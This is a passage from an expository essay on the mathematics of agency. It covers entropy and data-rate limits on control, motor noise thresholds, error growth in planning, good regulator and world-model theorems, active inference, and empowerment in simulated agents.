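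The limit applies to the total, so a single bit of information can reduce entropy by much more than one bit. The guide to the theorem describes a game in which a computer secretly picks a random string of five binary digits and a player tries to guess it. The computer outputs five zeros if the guess is right and its own string if not. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible. With no information, the best guess leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. Knowing the first digit reduces this to 4.85 bits, and knowing two digits reduces it to about 4.6. With four digits known, about 2.8 bits remain, and learning the fifth removes them all. The first digit is of little use without the others, as with a phone number.

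Like mutual information, a reduction in entropy doesn't show that an agent has achieved its goal. Someone who wants a lamp off, but always mistakes on for off and off for on, will press the button whenever the lamp is off and leave it alone whenever it is on. The lamp will always end up on, so they will have removed a full bit of entropy and got the opposite of what they wanted. Touchette and Lloyd therefore describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, and accept that control requires more.

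The theorem also fails for other measures of control. *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* describes a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is protected by a random 50-bit password. An agent that doesn't know the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one that knows it can send all million bits. If control is measured by how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, 50 bits of information can add almost a million bits of control.

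### How much sensing it takes to balance a stick

A bottle stays where it stopped while the machine moves the nozzle, but a stick balanced on a fingertip keeps tipping while the person reacts. If the stick is light, a metre long and weighted at the top, a small lean grows by a factor of about 1.9 every fifth of a second. If it is only ten centimetres long, the factor is about 7.2, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil.

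Let L be the factor by which the lean grows in each step if nobody corrects it. According to the data-rate theorem, an agent can keep the lean within limits only if sensing supplies more than log₂ L bits per step. If the lean doubles each step, for example, the agent needs more than 1 bit per step. With steps of a fifth of a second, the metre-long stick requires more than about 0.9 bits per step and the short one more than about 2.9. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul.

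The reason is that n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ states, as Kawan and Yüksel explain, so they allow a choice between at most 2ⁿ commands. Suppose the agent knows only that the top of the stick is within a range one centimetre wide. A step later, the range is L centimetres wide. A command can shift the range towards the upright position but can't narrow it. A reading of n bits can divide the range into 2ⁿ equal parts and identify the one that contains the top of the stick, which leaves a width of L/2ⁿ. Uncertainty shrinks from step to step only if 2ⁿ is greater than L.

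Sahai and Mitter show with an example in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that one bit per step is enough when L is 1.5. Suppose the quantity starts between −2 and 2, and unpredictable disturbances change it by up to 0.5 per step. The sensor reports only whether the quantity is positive. If it is, it lies between 0 and 2, so growth by a factor of 1.5 and a disturbance would leave it between −0.5 and 3.5. The controller subtracts 1.5, which brings it back to between −2 and 2. If the quantity isn't positive, the controller adds 1.5 instead. These crude corrections keep the quantity between −2 and 2 forever.

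If L is 2, the same sensor fails. A quantity between 0 and 2 would grow to between −0.5 and 4.5, and the best correction would leave it between −2.5 and 2.5. The range widens by half a unit on each side at every step.

The information must also arrive in time, a requirement that averages can hide. Sahai and Mitter show that the standard measure of a noisy channel's capacity isn't enough to tell whether a controller can use the channel, because that measure allows long delays. For example, a sensor might give perfect readings but fail at random. If L is 2, each missed reading doubles the deviation and quadruples its square. The average squared deviation stays finite only if fewer than one in four readings fail, however detailed the others are.

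Prediction can reduce the amount of sensing required, because the sensors have to supply only what the agent can't already work out. Sahai and Mitter mention a special case in which L is 4 and every disturbance is exactly +1 or −1. The theorem would normally require more than 2 bits per step for this L. A controller that knows the two possible disturbances needs only one bit per step, to learn which has just occurred, and can calculate everything else.

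### How much motor noise it can tolerate

Motor precision also has a threshold. Suppose sensing is perfect and motor noise grows with the command, as it does in muscles, so that the noise is a fixed fraction c of the command. If c is 0.1, a 10-centimetre movement typically misses by 1 centimetre, and a 20-centimetre movement by 2.

Suppose the quantity is currently x. The agent issues a command to reduce it by a fraction k, so the command is −kx. On average this leaves (1 − k)x, with motor noise of typical size ckx. What remains then grows by a factor of L. The average square of the quantity is therefore multiplied at each step by

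L²[(1 − k)² + c²k²].

A larger k corrects more of the deviation but adds more noise. The best compromise is k = 1/(1 + c²), which reduces the expression to L²c²/(1 + c²). The quantity shrinks only if this is less than 1, or in other words if

L² < 1 + 1/c².

If L is 2, c must be below about 0.58. The limit is about 0.63 for the metre-long stick but 0.14 for the ten-centimetre stick. Better sensing cannot raise these limits, because the calculation already assumes perfect sensing.

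Near the threshold, a small difference in precision has a large effect. With L = 2 and c = 0.5, the average square falls by a fifth at every step and after fifty steps is about 1/70,000 of its original size. With c = 0.6, it grows by about 6% per step and after fifty steps is 17 times its original size.

An agent that knows how noisy its movements are can also tolerate more noise. With c = 0.5, the best command corrects only 80% of the deviation. An agent that tried to correct all of it would multiply the average squared deviation by 4 × 0.25 = 1, leaving it unchanged. Someone with an unsteady hand may likewise do better with smaller corrections than by trying to correct the whole error at once.

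*Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) expresses this kind of limit in bits. The motor with c = 0.5 has a "control capacity" of ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.25), or about 1.16 bits per step, and the agent can hold the quantity only if this exceeds log₂ L. The bits it senses per step must also exceed log₂ L. An agent that takes in 3 bits per step but has a control capacity of 1.16 can't hold anything that grows by a factor of more than about 2.2 per step, and a better sensor won't help. The weakest capacity sets the limit here, whereas in the bottling task improving any of the three would help.

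Ranade and Sahai also show that the threshold depends on what counts as holding the quantity steady. The formula above concerns the quantity's average square, which rare but enormous deviations can dominate. An agent that can tolerate such deviations can succeed with more motor noise. But if the agent must guarantee that the quantity never exceeds a fixed limit, and the noise is bell-shaped, it can't succeed for any L greater than 1, because there is always some chance of an extremely large error.

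Sensor noise can cause the same problem if it grows with the reading, as when someone judges long distances less accurately than short ones. According to *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016), such noise imposes the same limit as motor noise that grows with the command, at least for agents whose commands are weighted sums of their readings. Noise of a fixed size keeps the quantity from settling exactly at the target, but it doesn't limit L.

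### When the agent is unsure what will happen

An agent may also be unsure how fast the quantity grows. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, worked out how much extra sensing this requires. Suppose the agent knows only that the growth factor lies between L − ε and L + ε, and that even the lowest possible value is above 1. For the class of controllers they studied, the number of bits per step must be greater than

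log₂[2 log(1 − ε) / log((L − ε)/(L + ε))].

With L = 2, this gives:

| Range of possible growth factors | Bits needed | Bits needed if the agent knew it was the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.25 | 1.54 |

An agent that is unsure of the growth factor therefore needs more bits than one that knows the factor has its worst possible value. An agent that knows the factor is 2.5 needs 1.32 bits, but one that thinks it could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 needs 1.44, because it can't choose a correction that suits every possibility.

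As ε approaches 1, the number of bits the agent needs grows without limit. To see why, suppose an agent with perfect sensors measures the quantity as exactly 10. If the growth factor is between 1.5 and 2.5, the quantity will grow to between 15 and 25. The best the agent can do is subtract 20, which leaves an error of up to 5, half the original deviation. But if ε were 1, the error could be as large as 10, and the agent might be no better off.

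Uncertainty about the growth factor also affects which sensor is best. Okano and Ishii found that the most efficient sensor divides the range into finer intervals far from the target than close to it. The same uncertainty has a larger effect when the quantity is large, so the agent needs more precise readings there to compensate.

*Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (Okano and Ishii, 2015) added uncertainty about the effects of commands. If the effect of a command can differ from the expected effect by up to a fraction δ in either direction, the agent can succeed only if ε + δL is less than 1, however much it senses. When the growth factor L is 2 and known exactly, the agent must know the effects of its commands to within 50%. When the growth factor is uncertain by ε = 0.5, it must know them to within 25%.

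The two kinds of uncertainty trade off, so an agent that knows its own body well can control something it knows less about. Uncertainty about the body matters more when the controlled quantity grows faster, because the condition multiplies δ by L. The agent needs larger commands to counteract faster growth, and the error in a command increases with its size.

These results also make it harder to separate prediction from precision. If a command has only 80% of its expected effect, the cause could be a wrong prediction or an unreliable motor. Okano and Ishii's condition covers both, because it allows the effect to take any value within the range at each step. The two causes differ in whether the agent could correct the error by learning. If its motor always falls 20% short, the agent can learn to issue larger commands, but it can't learn to anticipate random variation.

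### All-or-nothing success from graded capacities

A capacity can increase gradually while success at a given task appears suddenly. An agent whose sensors supply slightly less than log₂ L bits per step will eventually lose control of the stick, while one whose sensors supply slightly more can keep it upright if its predictions and movements are good enough. An observer who saw only this task might conclude that the two agents differed in kind.

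Across many tasks, the differences between agents look gradual. Two bits per step are enough to control quantities that grow by a factor of less than four each step, and three bits are enough for those that grow by a factor of less than eight. Each improvement in an agent's weakest capacity lets it control a few more things. So agency can be a matter of degree even if particular tasks have thresholds, and a sudden jump in performance isn't good evidence of a difference in kind.

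But the models omit much that affects whether real agents succeed. Most of them allow commands of any size, so they leave out strength. If a deviation doubles at each step (L = 2) and the agent can then reduce it by at most 10 units, the agent can never recover from a deviation of more than 10 units. A child with perfect senses, predictions and precision still couldn't hold up a falling wardrobe. The three-part claim should arguably include strength as a fourth capacity, at least for tasks that require force.

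The thresholds also apply to a single quantity that grows by a constant factor or by a factor within a known range. A real stick behaves this way only when it is nearly upright. Kawan and Yüksel point out that in nonlinear systems, where the growth rate depends on the state, staying close to a point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Knowing that an agent can do the first may not help much in predicting whether it can do the others.

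The models also assume a given goal and leave out the energy and time that sensing and computation take. Their agents don't learn from experience, whereas a person who picks up an unfamiliar stick soon learns how quickly it falls, which reduces ε and therefore the amount of sensing required.

The predictions in these models also reach only one step ahead. An agent can balance a stick without forming a plan, as long as it knows what its next correction will do. By contrast, someone who buys a train ticket in March for a wedding in June does so only because of what they expect to happen months later.

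## What can be proved about prediction and planning

An agent's planning horizon is the number of steps ahead it can predict accurately enough to guide its actions. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how the horizon depends on accuracy. Several theorems are relevant to the harder question of whether an agent could act well without predicting anything.

### How errors shorten the horizon

An agent can predict several steps ahead by predicting one step, treating the result as if it had already happened, and predicting the next step from there. Each step adds a new error, and the earlier errors may grow in the meantime. Let ε be the largest error the agent makes in predicting a single step, and let L be the factor by which an existing error can grow per step. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning by machines, proves that the error after T steps is at most

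ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already derived a bound of this kind for predictions that take the form of probabilities.

Suppose a robot playing a table game can plan a shot if it can predict the ball's position to within 100 millimetres. If errors double at each bounce (L = 2), the bound on the error after T bounces is (2^T − 1)ε, where ε is the one-step error. A robot with a one-step error of 1 millimetre can then predict six bounces (63 millimetres) but not seven (127 millimetres).

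Errors that don't grow still add up. If they all point the same way, the error after T steps is Tε. If they are independent, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so if ε is now the typical error in one step, the typical error after T steps is ε√T. Someone who walks along a wall in the dark and judges the distance by counting paces makes errors of roughly this sort, since some paces are a little long and others a little short. For a tolerance of 100 millimetres, the planning horizons are:

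| Error in one step | Errors double each step | Errors add up in one direction | Independent errors add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 6 steps | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.1 mm | 9 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| 0.01 mm | 13 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000,000 steps |

When errors double at each step, making predictions ten times as accurate extends the horizon by only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, steps on average. The same improvement makes the horizon a hundred times longer when errors are independent and add up.

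If L is less than 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however far ahead the agent looks. For example, it is easy to predict where a marble in a bowl will be in an hour, because it settles at the bottom. Similarly, a wedding guest can book a train months ahead. If the driver falls ill on the day, the railway finds another one, so the train still leaves at about the scheduled time. The guest can plan this far ahead partly because other people correct disturbances that would otherwise make the prediction wrong.

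One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can plan. Two agents with the same one-step error of 1 millimetre can have horizons of 6 and 10,000 steps. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) makes the same point about machines that learn to predict one step ahead, and trains its own system on longer predictions. According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), errors normally grow in tasks where objects touch and push each other, as when a robot hand turns something over.

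An agent can also predict the end result directly, without predicting the steps between. A commuter knows that the drive to work takes forty minutes without imagining each corner. *Beyond Myopic World Models* shows that this stops errors from compounding, but also states that it only moves the difficulty to learning, because distant outcomes can be harder to learn to predict.

The bounds describe the worst case, and real errors are often smaller. But planning tends to make errors matter more, because an agent that compares many plans and picks the one that looks best will often pick one it has overestimated. If a hundred plans are equally good and the agent's estimates of their value have independent, bell-shaped errors of typical size 1, it will overestimate the best-looking plan by about 2.5. With ten plans, it will overestimate it by about 1.5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*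 (2026) calls this "model exploitation" and warns that it gets worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

### Sensing again instead of predicting further

An agent that senses often can restart its predictions from each new reading. With L = 2 and a one-step error of 1 millimetre, a perfect reading after every third step keeps the error to at most 7 millimetres, and one after every sixth step keeps it to at most 63. With no readings, the error could exceed 8 metres after thirteen steps. If each reading is wrong by 1 millimetre, that error can also double at each step, so the agent that senses every third step may be wrong by 15 millimetres instead of 7.

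Engineers use this in model predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, takes a new reading and plans again. A driver in fog does much the same, steering by the fifty metres of road in view and adjusting as more of it appears.

The usual measure of success is regret, which is how much worse an agent performs than one that knew the whole future in advance. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) proves that for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, a predictive controller's regret falls exponentially as it predicts more steps ahead. If each extra step halved the regret, ten more steps would cut it about a thousandfold. Errors in distant predictions also matter exponentially less than errors in near ones. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*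 (2021) proves that regret becomes negligible if the number of steps predicted ahead is proportional to the logarithm of the total time. An agent controlling a system for a million steps therefore needs to look only twice as far ahead as one controlling it for a thousand.

Looking further ahead can even make control worse. In the simulations of *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), controllers with large prediction errors did best with a horizon of 20 steps. Ten steps were too few, but with horizons of 30 to 100 steps, regret fluctuated and rose because the controllers used distant predictions that were badly wrong.

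A short horizon is enough only if the agent can notice its mistakes early and undo them. A walker can follow a footpath by looking a few metres ahead, but someone crossing a desert has to decide how much water to carry before setting out, and can't get more if it runs out on the third day. The linear systems in these proofs don't include mistakes that can't be undone, so the proofs probably make short horizons look better than they are.

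### Is every good regulator a model?

Feedback can do a lot without prediction, and engineers had treated making a model as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show that it was compulsory, for brains as well as for control towers.

Their regulator responds to the state of a system as player R responds to a row in Ashby's game of colours, and it succeeds if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose the three rows of the game are equally likely, and R always chooses a column that gives red in rows 2 and 3. In row 1, R tosses a coin to choose between the left column, which gives red, and the middle column, which gives blue. The outcome is then red five times in six and blue once in six, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If R always chose left in row 1, the outcome would always be red and the entropy would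 be zero.

The proof generalises this. If a regulator varies its response to a state, and the responses lead to different outcomes, it can always lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. So the best regulators never mix responses in this way. They may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set those regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". The remaining regulators have one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

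That is a very weak sense of "model". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the fixed response can be the same for every state. Someone who presses a lamp's separate "off" button without looking at the lamp would count as having a model of it. The proof also covers only a single response to a state that the regulator knows perfectly, so the regulator doesn't have to predict anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the proof to outcomes that depend partly on chance, but the regulator still only gives a fixed response to a state, which isn't a prediction.

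Conant and Ashby use a cow to make a better case for anticipation. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. A regulator that responds only to errors like this can never remove all variation, because an error has to occur first. But when icy air blows past the cow, its temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. The cow benefits from a link between cold skin now and cold blood later, although an inherited reflex could supply that link without the cow forecasting anything.

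### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different theorem that covers agents with incomplete information. An observer first decides which combined states of the agent and its environment count as success. The agent is a good regulator if those states include a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can interpret every such agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently as sensor readings come in, and acting so that, by its own beliefs, it always succeeds.

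Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and a simple thermostat turns the heating on for the next step whenever it reads less than 20 degrees. If the heating is on and the room is between 19 and 20 degrees, then a step later the heating will be off and the room will be between 20 and 21, and a step after that both will be back where they started. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 20 degrees while the heating is on, and between 20 and 21 while it is off. These beliefs also change correctly, since anyone who held the first belief and knew the heating's effect would infer the second.

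Yet the thermostat does not calculate what the temperature will be. The observer knew that a step of heating adds one degree, and put that knowledge into the interpretation. An observer who also knew that the room started at 19.3 degrees could attribute more precise beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and describe their theorem as a mathematical relative of Dennett's intentional stance.

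They also accept that the beliefs can be trivial. Their theorem applies to a doorstop, which an observer can interpret as holding a single belief that never changes, as well as to a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Allowing trivial beliefs lets the theorem cover the simple simulated creatures that seem to do their tasks without any model, but it also means that success at regulation alone does not show how much an agent predicts.

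### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They show that the observer can use a competent agent's choices to recover facts about the world that the observer didn't supply. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is information that can be used to predict how the environment changes under each available action, so here it consists of estimates of those probabilities.

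The agent is "goal-conditioned", meaning that it chooses its actions to suit whichever of many goals it is given. A goal may require the agent to achieve several sub-goals in order, the number of which is the goal's depth, n. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

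The failure rate d limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth n.

Either-or goals reveal what such an agent expects. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.7. An experimenter who has never touched the door gives the robot a choice between two ways to succeed:

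- press a red button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a blue button, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times

After pressing a button, the robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely result. If k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a flawless robot presses blue. If k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses red. The experimenter can learn that the door opens about seven times in ten by raising k from 0 to 10 and noting where the robot switches buttons.

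A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because it may choose the less likely result only if that result is at least 90% as likely as the other. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could press either button when k is 6 or 7, so its choices would give a less precise estimate.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the button adds another. Ten pushes therefore make a goal of depth 21. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

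√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

With a failure rate of zero, the bound equals the standard deviation of the share of successes over (n − 1)/2 attempts. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound falls from √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, at depth 11 (five pushes of the door) to √(0.5/90), or about 0.07, at depth 101 (fifty pushes).

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. With d = 0.9, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.22, slightly lower than the bound for the much more reliable agent at depth 11. An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long tasks must therefore encode quite a lot about its world. Rare events are an exception. If the door opens only one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 101 with d = 0.1 is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability of the door opening, so the agent needn't distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

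The theorem also shows how a wrong prediction can ruin performance. Suppose the door opens on four pushes in five, but the robot acts as if it opened on only half of them. If the robot had to bet on whether fifty pushes would open the door more than thirty times, it would bet that they wouldn't, and its chance of winning would be about one in a thousand.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to achieve.

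### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. A robot that has to open the door with its next movement needs to know only whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. If pulling had a 10% chance of working, the robot would push whether pushing had a 90% chance or a 20% chance, so we can't work out either probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer useful bounds on any of the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent with only such goals, even if the agent is perfect. The same is presumably true of a bacterium that does whatever improves its situation now.

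The theorem also does not cover an agent with a single fixed routine, however long, because the proof needs the agent to do well at a series of related goals. A newly hatched turtle that heads for the bright horizon may achieve its goal very reliably, but nobody can give it a different goal.

The theorem also shows only that competence requires a model, not that a model is enough for competence. An agent could know exactly how often the door opens and still press the wrong button because it planned badly. Richens and colleagues stress that the model they recover is information contained in the agent's choices as a whole. The agent might never use it to plan, so the theorem isn't evidence that the brain contains a forward model.

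The theorem doesn't measure motor precision either, because the failure rate compares an agent with the best that anyone could do using the same actions. If the door often stays shut because the robot's arm shakes, the shaking only lowers P. A robot with a very shaky arm could have a failure rate of zero and an accurate model of its own clumsiness, and still hardly ever get through the door.

The theorem supports only part of the claim that agency depends on prediction. An agent that is competent at many goals that take several steps must encode accurate information about what its actions do. But improving that information doesn't guarantee that the agent becomes more competent.

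### Chance, hidden states and partial competence

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes do, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose buttons by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. The extended proof also gives a looser bound. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 at depth 101, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random. At depth 11 it is about 0.59, which is too large to be useful.

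Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't fully observe its environment. Taken literally, it holds even for an agent whose sensors always give the same reading, which seems to make sensing irrelevant. This is because the goals refer to the real states of the world, which the agent may not be able to see. The blind robot can still press the right button if it somehow knows how often the door opens. It can then reach the door by wandering at random, because the goals set no time limit, though it might never find out that it had succeeded.

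But the robot must have got its knowledge of the door from somewhere, such as a designer or earlier experience with better sensors. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could meet them perfectly without knowing the world at all. The result might also fail if speed mattered, so it doesn't show that agents can do without sensing. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers the related case of an agent that isn't told which task or environment it faces. The agent has to work this out from its own history, so its memory must hold the information that the experimenter would otherwise supply.

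A more serious problem is that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions only by its goal and the current state will exceed any failure rate below 100% once its goals are deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time, such as what happens when the agent pushes one particular door. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices must closely reflect the transition's true probability. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the bound from Richens and colleagues.

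Lu and colleagues built a maze with 625 cells. They put a key and a door at places where an agent had passed these tests, and a pen and some paper at places where it had failed them. The agent took nearly the best route to fetch the key and open the door. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops. To run the tests, the experimenter must already know the true probabilities, which is hard almost anywhere except in a simulated maze. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, a false model of the world can fit its behaviour as well as the test requires.

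Predictive accuracy, like control, therefore can't be expressed as a single number. Someone may know exactly how their car behaves on ice but have no idea what a horse will do.

### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". According to Richens and colleagues, Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any explicit representation of the world.

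The way errors grow gives this view some support. A new sensor reading carries over no errors from earlier predictions, and where errors double at every step, even a large improvement in prediction extends it by only a few steps. For a task like following a footpath, it therefore makes sense to put effort into looking more often. But looking reveals only the present state of the world, so a traveller at a fork can see both paths and still not know which one ends at a cliff.

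Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general competence. This refutes Brooks only if he meant the same thing by "model". He objected to explicit representations, such as a map that a robot consults before it moves, whereas the theorem concerns information implicit in an agent's choices. A robot built entirely from reflexes could be consistent with both views if it had enough well-chosen reflexes to do well at every goal. But the theorem rules out a robot that does well at many long tasks while its behaviour contains no accurate information about what its actions do. Brooks could still be right about agents with a narrower range of goals, which may include most animals.

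### Prediction as the cause of movement

All of these results treat predicting and moving as separate: the agent predicts what an action would do, then acts. Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, ties the two together. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe an agent completely by two models, one of what it predicts will happen if it acts in a certain way and one of what it prefers to happen. The agent favours actions with a low sum of two quantities:

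- Risk is how far the predicted course of events differs from the preferred one.
- Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world.

Suppose someone can walk home by a short dark path or a long lit one. The dark path might have a risk of 0.2 bits but an ambiguity of 0.9, because she would see little on the way, while the lit path has a risk of 0.5 and an ambiguity of 0.1. The totals are 1.1 and 0.6, so she takes the lit path. Da Costa and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people who lose their keys at night look under the streetlight first. On this account, people choose how to move partly to get good sensory information.

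The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others also apply the theory to the muscles. In their view, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations that the arm would produce if it were already moving towards the cup. This prediction takes the place of a command in the usual sense, and reflexes contract the muscles until the actual sensations match it.

If this is right, motor precision and predictive accuracy overlap, because a motor command is itself an expectation and both measure the gap between expected and actual sensations. An agent can close that gap by correcting its expectations or by moving, so accurate predictions might show that it understands the world well or controls it well.

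We probably can't tell from behaviour alone whether the theory of active inference is right. Da Costa and colleagues argue that any agent that learns from rewards and meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some choice of predictions and preferences. That makes the theory very general, but describing an agent this way doesn't show that it works this way. The same is true of the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a doorstop.

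Even if the theory is right that predictions drive the muscles, sensing, prediction and control of movement can still vary separately. A tremor scatters the points where the hand ends up whether the signal to the muscles was a command or a prediction, and fog reduces what the eyes take in either way. But if the theory is right, losing prediction should impair even a slow, simple movement that needs no planning, whereas if prediction only helps an agent choose and correct its movements, losing it should do the most harm to fast movements and long plans.

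## Single-number measures of agency in simulated agents

How much sensing, prediction and precision an agent needs depends on its task. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single number that measures how much agency an agent has, whatever its task. They usually compute it for simulated agents, because a programmer knows exactly what every action in a simulated world does.

### Empowerment on a grid

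An agent's actions can be treated as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Empowerment is the largest number of bits that it can send in this way. The measure dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment*. In symbols,

empowerment = max I(A;S),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading that follows the last of them. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing how often to take each sequence. Touchette and Lloyd had earlier used information theory to analyse a single step of control, and empowerment covers any number of steps.

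Suppose a robot can move one cell north, south, east or west on a grid, and its sensors detect which cell it has reached. If every move works, the robot has four distinguishable outcomes, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

If the robot's sensors can't distinguish east from west, its four moves produce only three different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To send that much information from its actions to its sensors, the robot must move east or west a third of the time in total. If it made all four moves equally often, half its readings would be "east or west", and it would send only 1.5 bits.

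If the sensors work but a fault replaces half of the robot's moves with one picked at random from the four, the robot goes the way it chose five times in eight and each other way one time in eight. This leaves about 1.55 bits of uncertainty about where it will end up, so its empowerment is about 0.45 bits. With both faults, its empowerment is about 0.34 bits.

Empowerment therefore reflects both sensing and motor precision, but it can't show which of them is at fault. This is clearest when positions vary continuously. An agent with perfect sensors and movements would then have infinite empowerment, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensors and limits the strength of the actions. In the simplest case, if M is the largest variance of the positions that the agent can command, V the variance of its sensor noise and W that of its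 motor noise, empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + M/(V + W)).

If M is 60, an agent with V = 1 and W = 3 and an agent with V = 3 and W = 1 both score 2 bits, although the first moves imprecisely and the second senses imprecisely.

### Boxes and signals

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for an agent on an endless grid in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. At each step the agent could stay still or move to a neighbouring cell, and its sensor registered its exact position. In five steps it could reach any of 61 cells, so its five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, wherever it started. The researchers then added a box that filled one cell. The empowerment of the agent, at different distances from the box, was:

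| | Agent doesn't perceive the box | Agent perceives the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box can't move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An immovable box slightly reduced the empowerment of an agent close to it by blocking some paths. A box the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose between about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Empowerment rose only if the agent could perceive the box.

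The result supports the idea that sensing adds to agency, but only when the agent senses something its actions can change. Perceiving the immovable box added nothing, because no action could change its position. Yet perceiving things one can't change is often useful, as when a sailor sees a rock and steers round it. The original measure also assumes that the agent chooses all n actions in advance, so it doesn't count reactions to events along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a later version that counts them.

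In another simulation, Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent a sensor with 16 possible readings that roughly indicated the direction of a signal source. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the set of moves that gave the most empowerment over four steps. Near the source, four different moves were enough to reach 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow. When the agent started 20 cells away and each move could cover at most four cells in each direction, the best set of moves gave only 2.81 bits, because the agent couldn't reach the far side of the source in four steps. Longer moves raised this to 4 bits, but only a better sensor could have raised it further because, as with balancing a stick, the weaker capacity set the limit.

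### Knowledge and goals

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether an agent knows what its actions do. Suppose someone rewires the robot on the grid so that its "north" button moves it east, "east" moves it south, and so on. Each button still leads reliably to a different cell, so the robot still has 2 bits of empowerment, even if it doesn't know about the rewiring and goes the wrong way every time.

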